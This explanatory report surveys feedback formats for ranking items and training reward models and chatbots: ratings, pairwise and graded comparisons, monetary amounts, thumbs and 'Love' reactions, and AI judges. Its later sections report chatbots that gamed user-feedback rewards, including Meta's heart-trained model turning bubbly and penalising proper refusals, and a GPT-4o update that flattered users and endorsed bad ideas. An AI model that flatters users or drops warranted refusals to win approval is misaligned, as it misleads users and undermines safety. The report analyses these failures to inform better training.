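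A system can also mix formats if it has a way to put their answers on the same scale. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, do this by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. For a thumbs-up, the imaginary item is just good enough to deserve one. If t is its latent value, the simplest version of the model is:

> P(thumbs-up for A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − t)))

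The system estimates the threshold t along with the values of the real items. Suppose A gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time and also beats B 73% of the time. Then A is 1 above the threshold and 1 above B, so B is at the threshold. The model therefore predicts that B will get a thumbs-up half the time, even if nobody has rated it. The ratings also set a zero point for the values, which comparisons alone can't do.

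Fageot and colleagues found that a mixture can beat either format alone on the same budget when the order of the best items matters most and the system focuses its comparisons on those items.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, developed a method for deciding which format to use at each step. The goal is to find the best few items in a large set. For each item, the program keeps an estimate of its value and of how uncertain that estimate is. It then repeats these steps:

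1. Set a cut-off so that the expected number of items above it equals the number to be chosen.
2. For each item, calculate the expected loss from having it on the wrong side of the cut-off.
3. Choose the rating or comparison that is expected to reduce the total loss most for its cost.
4. Update the estimates with the person's answer.

Suppose an item's estimated value is 1 below the cut-off, with a standard deviation of 1. Its true value may be above the cut-off, so leaving it out carries an expected loss of 0.083. If the estimate is 3 below the cut-off with the same standard deviation, the expected loss is only 0.0004, and another judgement would be wasted on it. If the estimate is 1 below but the standard deviation is 2, the expected loss rises to 0.40. The program requests judgements mainly on items that are close to the cut-off or still poorly known. Near the end of the budget, it switches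 to judgements that could immediately improve the final selection.

Goldberger and Rudi tested this in simulations where ratings were right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%. When a comparison used three times as much of the budget as a rating, the program spent most of the first half of the budget on thumbs ratings, spread almost evenly at first. It then moved gradually to comparisons between items near the cut-off. Users followed a similar order with the slider in Takagi, Ohya and Ohsaki's experiment, giving rough scores and then refining them by comparing neighbours.

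Using only ratings worked poorly. The loss, meaning how much less the chosen items were worth than the true best ones, was 1.3 to 16 times the loss from mixing ratings and comparisons. Using only comparisons worked about as well as the mixture when a comparison cost twice as much as a rating. When a comparison cost three times as much, the loss grew by 57–167% with comparisons alone and by 43–88% with the mixture.

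A team may not need the full algorithm to decide when to switch between ratings and comparisons. Spending half the budget on each did worse than the adaptive schedule in 22 of 24 tests, but by at most 29%. This simpler plan still used the algorithm to choose which items to judge.

The method can fail when its assumptions about accuracy are wrong. In one test, people were more accurate than the program assumed, with 85% of ratings and 90% of comparisons correct. The loss was 41% higher with 80 items, and 74% higher with 160, than when the program used the true accuracy. After a few thumbs-up, the program overestimated the probability that certain items were good and began collecting comparisons between them before it had enough ratings of the others.

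The program also works best when it receives each answer before choosing the next question. Collecting the judgements in four large batches raised the loss by 31–145%, while using 32 smaller batches raised it by 5–8%. A team can therefore have several people work in parallel if it updates the program often. All these results come from simulated evaluators that never tire.

### Replacing people with AI raters

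Replacing people with AI raters avoids the limit that fatigue puts on the number of judgements, but an AI rater's answers are useful only if they agree with those of the people it replaces.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research, where no program can check which proposal is better. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To get reliable labels, the team kept only judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

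The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. The team estimates that another researcher would do so on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general agent benchmarks.

With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so Fable 5's result is only weak evidence that it does better than guessing. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is more convincing, though the human figure is also an estimate, because different researchers may have scored the two proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

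The models may also have been capable of better judgements. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that people in *TASTE* spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that Fable 5 did little written reasoning and had no web search. More time could improve both the people's and the models' judgements.

A large number of AI judgements can make up for their low quality if their errors are independent. A majority vote of 101 independent raters who are each right 60% of the time would be right about 98% of the time. Repeated runs of the same model don't meet this condition, because they share the model's biases. If the model tends to choose the wrong proposal in a particular pair, more runs make the majority vote more likely to be wrong. Different models may also share some errors, so a mixed panel still needs checking against people.

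Researchers can also improve the human labels. Baig and colleagues found that agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion. After discussion, it was 68% for judgements the researchers were strongly confident about, and keeping only pairs with a large difference in scores raised it to 77%. A model that does well on such clear cases may still do badly on the close ones that were left out.

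Measuring an AI rater's agreement with people to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 human-labelled pairs. That can be relatively little labelling if the AI rater then judges 100,000 other pairs, but the labelled pairs need to come from the same kind of material as the others. A team also has to repeat the check with each new model, because a model that does well on other tasks may still be a poor judge, as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were on these proposals.

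## Feedback formats in the training of language models

A judgement changes a language model through a loss function, a formula for penalising scores that conflict with the judgement. Each feedback format needs its own loss function, so the buttons in a labelling interface partly determine what the model learns.

### One pair of answers under four losses

The reader rates two of the answers about the blue sky. Answer A, which is clear, gets 4 out of 5, and answer C, which uses the vocabulary of a physics lecturer, gets 3. In a graded comparison with three strengths ("slightly better", "better" and "much better"), the reader calls A "better". Suppose a half-trained reward model scores A at 3.2 and C at 2.7, a gap of 0.5.

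For a plain comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the reader's choice. With σ for the logistic curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)):

> pairwise loss = −log σ(score of A − score of C)

Ratings usually go into a regression, which penalises the squared distance between each score and its rating:

> regression loss = (score of A − 4)² + (score of C − 3)²

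For graded comparisons, Meta's Llama 2 team introduced a margin in 2023. The margin m grows with the stated strength, for example 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

> margin loss = −log σ(score of A − score of C − m)

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies the pairwise loss by m. This "scaled loss" works like showing the model the stronger preferences more often.

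In this table, the push is how fast the penalty falls as a score rises. A negative push lowers the score.

| Loss | Judgement used | Penalty | Push on A's score | Push on C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | A preferred | 0.47 | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| Regression | A is 4, C is 3 | 0.73 | +1.60 | +0.60 |
| Margin | A "better", m = 2 | 1.70 | +0.82 | −0.82 |
| Scaled | A "better", m = 2 | 0.95 | +0.76 | −0.76 |

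Regression raises both scores, because the reader rated both answers higher than the model did. The other three raise A and lower C, since a comparison doesn't show whether the answers are good or bad overall.

The margin and scaled losses look alike here, but they differ once the model has learned the preference. At a gap of 3, the push on A is 0.05 with the pairwise loss, 0.09 with the scaled loss and 0.27 with the margin loss, so the margin loss keeps widening the gap when the other two add little to it.

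The margin of 3 for "much better" is chosen by hand rather than estimated from the data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns how large the gap between two scores has to be before people say "slightly better", "better" or "much better". The paper compares this method with three hand-set ones, using three base models, two training datasets and two benchmarks. The main version of the learned method did best in 7 of the 12 combinations. Among the hand-set methods, the margin loss did best in four combinations, the scaled loss in five and a third method in three, so none of them was a safe default.

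A thumbs-up or thumbs-down concerns one answer, so its loss needs only one score:

> after a thumbs-up: −log σ(score); after a thumbs-down: −log(1 − σ(score))

An answer that scores 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.47 after a thumbs-up and 0.97 after a thumbs-down. A score of zero now means an even chance of a thumbs-up.

Many teams skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the pairwise loss to the language model itself. An answer's score is then a measure of how much more probable training has made it:

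> score = β × log(probability of the answer now / probability before training)

The constant β sets the units of this score, which can also be used with margins and regression. A method called KTO trains on single good-or-bad labels in a similar way.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Comparisons became the usual format after Christiano and colleagues used them in 2017. According to Whitfill and Slocum's *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), Christiano's team and later researchers avoided numerical scores because they worried that scores would be noisy, that people would use the scale in different ways, and that scoring would take more mental effort.

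Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested how much the choice of format matters. They had people and an AI model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, rate answers from 1 to 7. They also collected pairwise comparisons of the same answers, with ties allowed. To compare the two formats, they turned the ratings into choices by checking which answer was rated higher. The formats disagreed about 60% of the time, but most of those disagreements involved a tie.

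| Result of the two formats | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same result, including a tie in both | 41% | 42% |
| A tie in one format only | 45% | 49% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

If two answers both get a 6 but a person who sees them side by side prefers one, the ratings and the comparison count as disagreeing. Much of the 60% disagreement therefore comes from rounding to a seven-level scale. It is more worrying that when ratings and comparisons both produced a winner, the winners were different about a third of the time.

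People also disagree with one another when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices in pairwise comparisons with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 63% agreement. Scoring the table the same way also gives 63% agreement between people's ratings and their comparisons. By this measure, changing the format altered the result about as much as changing the annotator.

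The team then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, a small language model wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the best. Evaluators judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the small model's win rate.

| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared answers | Gain when people rated answers |
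|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained in the same format. But with 553 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 0.7-point lead for ratings in the last column could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that the model trained on comparisons did better when people compared responses, and that the two models were about equal when people rated them. The comparisons also cost $600 to collect, against $150 for the ratings, partly because the AI model judged every pair in both orders.

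### Collecting both and combining them

In most studies, ratings and comparisons come from different answers or different people. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the chip company Nvidia, collected both from the same people on the same answers. For each prompt, three to five annotators first rated two answers on a five-level scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then gave a graded comparison. The team left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for differences, but they could mark both answers as invalid.

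The difference between the two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the graded preference, partly because the same person gave both within minutes. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons captured differences that the five-level ratings missed.

The team trained reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

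| Training | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Pairwise loss | 91.5% |
| Margin loss | 91.5% |
| Scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Regression first, then pairwise loss | 92.7% |
| Regression first, then margin loss | 93.0% |
| Regression first, then scaled loss | 93.7% |

Ratings and graded comparisons scored about the same, at 93.0% and 92.7%, provided that the loss made good use of the stated strength of preference. Training on ratings first and comparisons second did best, and a further adjustment to that model's weights raised its score to 94.1%. The gaps are small, and with this many test pairs each figure has a standard error of roughly half a point. The evidence that the methods are about equal is therefore stronger than the evidence for their ranking.

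The feedback format also affects how a team can use the reward model. Regression scores stay close to the rating scale, where 0 means not helpful and 4 means perfectly helpful, so a team can, for example, discard every answer that scores below 3. The best comparison-trained model gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7, which are meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

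The choice of loss mattered much less for the language models trained on this data than for the reward models. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests graded by an AI judge, DPO scored 52.8 when it ignored preference strength, 52.6 with a margin and 52.9 with scaling. Two reinforcement-learning algorithms that used the best reward model scored 58.6 and 85.0. A team choosing between a margin and a scaled loss may therefore gain more by reconsidering its training algorithm.

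### Can comparisons weigh a large gain against a small one?

Suppose a developer must choose between two new versions of a chatbot. Version 1 corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, while version 2 improves the wording of two other answers. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, the medical fix is worth 100 and each wording improvement is worth 0.2. Pairwise comparisons record one win for version 1 and two for version 2.

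They prove that no algorithm can get around this problem with comparisons alone. A second developer might agree with the first about which answer is better on every prompt but care much more about wording. The two would give identical comparisons, so any algorithm would have to choose the same version for both, and that choice would be wrong for one of them.

The proof assumes that each comparison records only which answer is better. When choices are noisy, the Bradley–Terry model can also estimate the size of the gap from how often people choose the worse answer. Whitfill and Slocum raise two objections to relying on this. First, training sets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so there is no frequency to measure. Second, frequency shows how easy a difference is to see, which may have little to do with how much it matters. People will choose a text without a spelling mistake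 nearly every time, just as they will choose one without a dangerous dosage.

Their alternative is to ask how much money an improvement would be worth. They collected such answers for more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot replies, and the annotators reported that each pair took only 6–10% longer. No money changed hands. The team divided each annotator's figures by their standard deviation, to correct for generous and frugal annotators, and trained with a squared loss:

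> loss = (score of the better answer − score of the worse answer − amount offered)²

In the most direct test, annotators chose between two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could judge each model as a whole. Training on the amounts favoured the model the annotator wanted in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO on plain comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts favoured a model the annotator liked at least as much as the other 92% of the time, compared with 33% for DPO.

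Full training on the real data gave more modest results. The two methods gave the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the results were weighted by the amounts people offered, the method trained on amounts scored 56.7% and the other 52.8%. It did worse on questions of style (55.6% against 66.7%), as expected if it gives up small gains for large ones. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 5.9%, compared with 3.8% for the other method. In a simulation it produced answers with 50% higher average reward, but the simulation's labels were exact reward differences, which no annotator could supply.

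A related problem arises when users want different things. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how well training on comparisons serves users on average. It defines distortion as the highest average value that any model could give users, divided by the average value that the trained model gives them. A distortion of 2 means that users get, on average, half the value that was possible.

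Suppose one user in five values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other four value A at 0 and B at 0.12. The average value of A is 0.20, about twice that of B. If each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference in value multiplied by 5, the first group chooses A 99% of the time and the others, despite their weak preference, choose B 65% of the time. Overall, B wins 52% of the comparisons despite its lower average value, because each user casts one vote per comparison, however strong their preference.

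Gölz and colleagues write β for the multiplier, which was 5 in this example. They prove that if each user makes one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least about β/2 in some cases. The usual RLHF method can do much worse when training has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it normally does. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the β/2 limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in a majority of comparisons. These results describe worst cases, and they don't show how much value a typical chatbot loses.

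### Are strength labels too noisy to help?

Asking people how strong their preference is helps only if they can report it reliably. In Wang and colleagues' data, agreement on the raw graded preferences was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropping pairs with a wide spread raised agreement to 0.84, but selecting similar judgements would raise agreement even if those judgements were wrong.

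*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested several signals of preference strength on the same data, in which four people had judged each pair of chatbot answers. The method uses only the order of the strengths. If one annotator calls the first preference "clear" and the second "slight", training pushes the scores of the first pair further apart than those of the second, but does not specify how much further. Strengths are compared within one annotator's work, which also helps because one person's "clear" may be another's "slight".

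Stated strength improved accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 0.6 percentage points over plain comparisons, a difference that was not statistically significant. Response time did worse than stated strength, perhaps because annotators were also answering other questions during the timed period. Agreement among the four annotators worked best, improving accuracy by 3.0 points. With this signal, the reward model matched the plain method's final score using about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement is free only for a team that already pays several people to judge each pair.

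The two labels "clear" and "slight" also measure strength very coarsely, and many preferences shared the same label, which left few differences to learn from. The result is a good reason to be cautious about quick strength labels, but it doesn't refute the case for asking about money, where people can give a much wider range of answers.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether stronger preference labels are more reliable in HelpSteer3, the successor to Nvidia's dataset. They set aside one annotator's vote and calculated the preference strength from the others. When the others all preferred the same answer, the vote set aside agreed with them 96% of the time if their preference was slight and every time if it was stronger, so stronger labels mark more dependable preferences. These figures are high because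 the test left out every pair on which the other annotators disagreed. The test also can't show that "much better" means three times as much as "slightly better".

Their own training method combines margins with an estimate of how uncertain the judgements on each prompt are and a correction for answer length. It won 65–68% of its comparisons with ordinary DPO, with a reward model as judge. Because the method changes three things at once, the result doesn't show how much the strength labels contributed.

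*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) avoids strength labels by taking two pairs of responses and asking whether A's lead over B is greater than C's lead over D. The gap in the weaker pair serves as the margin for the stronger pair. One version of the method ranked about 8 percentage points more test pairs correctly than the nearest alternative, and beat a method that used the underlying scores directly. But the comparisons in that experiment came from AI-generated scores. A person would have to read four responses for each question, so long responses would quickly use up a judgement budget.

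### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Random mistakes, like careless clicks, shrink the gap that a reward model learns between two answers, but with enough data the model still learns the right order. If half of the labels are coin tosses, the better answer's share of the choices is only half as far above 50%, so a team needs about four times as many comparisons to establish the order equally well. If a quarter of the labels are coin tosses, it needs about 1.8 times as many.

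Afsharrad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they deliberately corrupted graded comparisons. Their reward model did as well on RewardBench with 25% of labels replaced at random as it did with clean data, and it still learned something useful with 50% replaced.

Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted labels by one level, as a lenient or harsh annotator might. Their model can move its boundaries to compensate, and it still worked when every label was shifted. Scores across these tests ranged from 0.808 to 0.846, against 0.843 with clean labels. The lowest score is 3.5 points below the clean result, a drop nearly as large as their method's 4.1-point lead over the margin loss in the same setting, though they describe performance as essentially unchanged.

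Neither experiment covers errors that favour a particular kind of answer, such as fluent text with a hidden mistake. Adding more labels with this bias only makes the reward model more consistent in rewarding fluency.

Real datasets also differ in ways that collecting more labels of the same kind can't fix. Wang and colleagues report that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on any one of three earlier public datasets got no more than 60% of RewardBench's difficult chat pairs right, where guessing gives 50%. The same model trained on their own ratings exceeded 80%. They attribute the gap to noisy labels in the earlier datasets, but the prompts and answers also differed.

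### AI judges have different faults in each format

When an AI model compares two answers, its choice can depend on which one it sees first. Wang and colleagues cite estimates of 25–75% for this position bias in GPT-4 and Claude models from 2023. In their own data, human annotators preferred the second answer only 5 percentage points more often than the first. This difference may not be bias, since the second answer also tended to get higher ratings.

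Bansal and colleagues dealt with position bias by showing GPT-3.5-Turbo every pair in both orders and recording a tie when its choice changed. The result was a tie on 47% of pairs, compared with 31% for people. Scoring one answer at a time removes the order effect, but the model gave most answers a 5 or 6 out of 7 and almost never gave a 7, which people gave often. Its ratings tied on 57% of pairs, compared with 41% for people's.

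A team can therefore reduce position bias by paying for each comparison twice, once in each order, and can address bunched scores with a finer scale or more detailed instructions. Swapping the order also helped when Wang and colleagues trained a model to write a comparison of two answers and then name the better one. Adding a copy of every training pair in the opposite order raised the model's accuracy from 86.8% to 88.1%.

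Some biases affect both formats because they come from the judge's preferences. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with a rival whose training data probably included judgements by GPT-4. On difficult chat pairs labelled by people, the two models were within 2.2 percentage points of each other. On pairs labelled by GPT-4, the rival led by 11 to 19 points, most likely because it had learned GPT-4's preferences.

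### What users reward with a click

Paid annotators judge whatever a team gives them, but users click feedback buttons only when they choose to. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied a coding assistant for nine weeks and found that users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%. *UXBench* (2026) suggests that users rarely click because it does almost nothing to help them finish their task. It also uses indirect signs of dissatisfaction, such as asking the same question again or sending a new message too soon to have read the reply.

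A more detailed scale is unlikely to attract more clicks. In interface tests reported in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants mostly preferred thumbs up or down to the alternatives. They found a five-star scale unclear and needlessly detailed, and one complained of "too many shades of gray". But when a reply seemed harmful, some participants looked for a way to report it other than the thumbs. A low count of thumbs-down may therefore leave out the most serious failures.

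The feedback users do give sometimes favors the wrong behavior. *WildReward* (2026), which extracts feedback from ordinary conversations, notes that users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two collections of chats and found that the messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. A model trained only to please these users would learn to refuse less often.

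*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot on "Love" reactions, hearts that users can attach to a reply. About one reply in 1,000 received a heart. The hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and often came at the end of a chat. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict them, using the single-answer loss above. An answer without a heart counted as a negative example, even though most satisfied users never click.

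To give the model enough hearts to learn from, the team raised their share of the training data from 0.1% to 10%. If the extra examples are otherwise typical, this multiplies the odds of a heart by 111 for every answer. That makes the predicted probabilities far too high but leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, and training a chatbot depends mainly on the ranking.

The reward model's predictions were accurate on average. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the real rate of hearts. Meta then trained three versions that gave this reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In live tests with at least a million prompts each, hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3.

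A rise of 28% means about three more hearts in every 10,000 replies. Training the chatbot to earn them made its tone noticeably more "positive and bubbly", and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When training put too much weight on hearts, the chatbot learned to end with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The reward model also penalised proper refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the penalty.

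OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. Because OpenAI didn't blame the ratings alone, the episode is better evidence against giving them too much weight than against using them at all.

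Meta made limited use of thumbs ratings in another project. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot for social conversation, built between January 2024 and April 2025. Annotators compared two replies at each turn of a conversation, and the team trained its main reward models on these judgements. It also trained models to predict five kinds of user behaviour, including hearts, thumbs-down and written feedback, but kept only the two that predicted whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. The team used these predictions to help select replies for the chatbot to imitate, but considered their use in reinforcement learning an open research question. It also checked whether the selected replies were longer or had more emojis or stock phrases than the rejected ones, so that it could catch such habits before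 the chatbot learned them.
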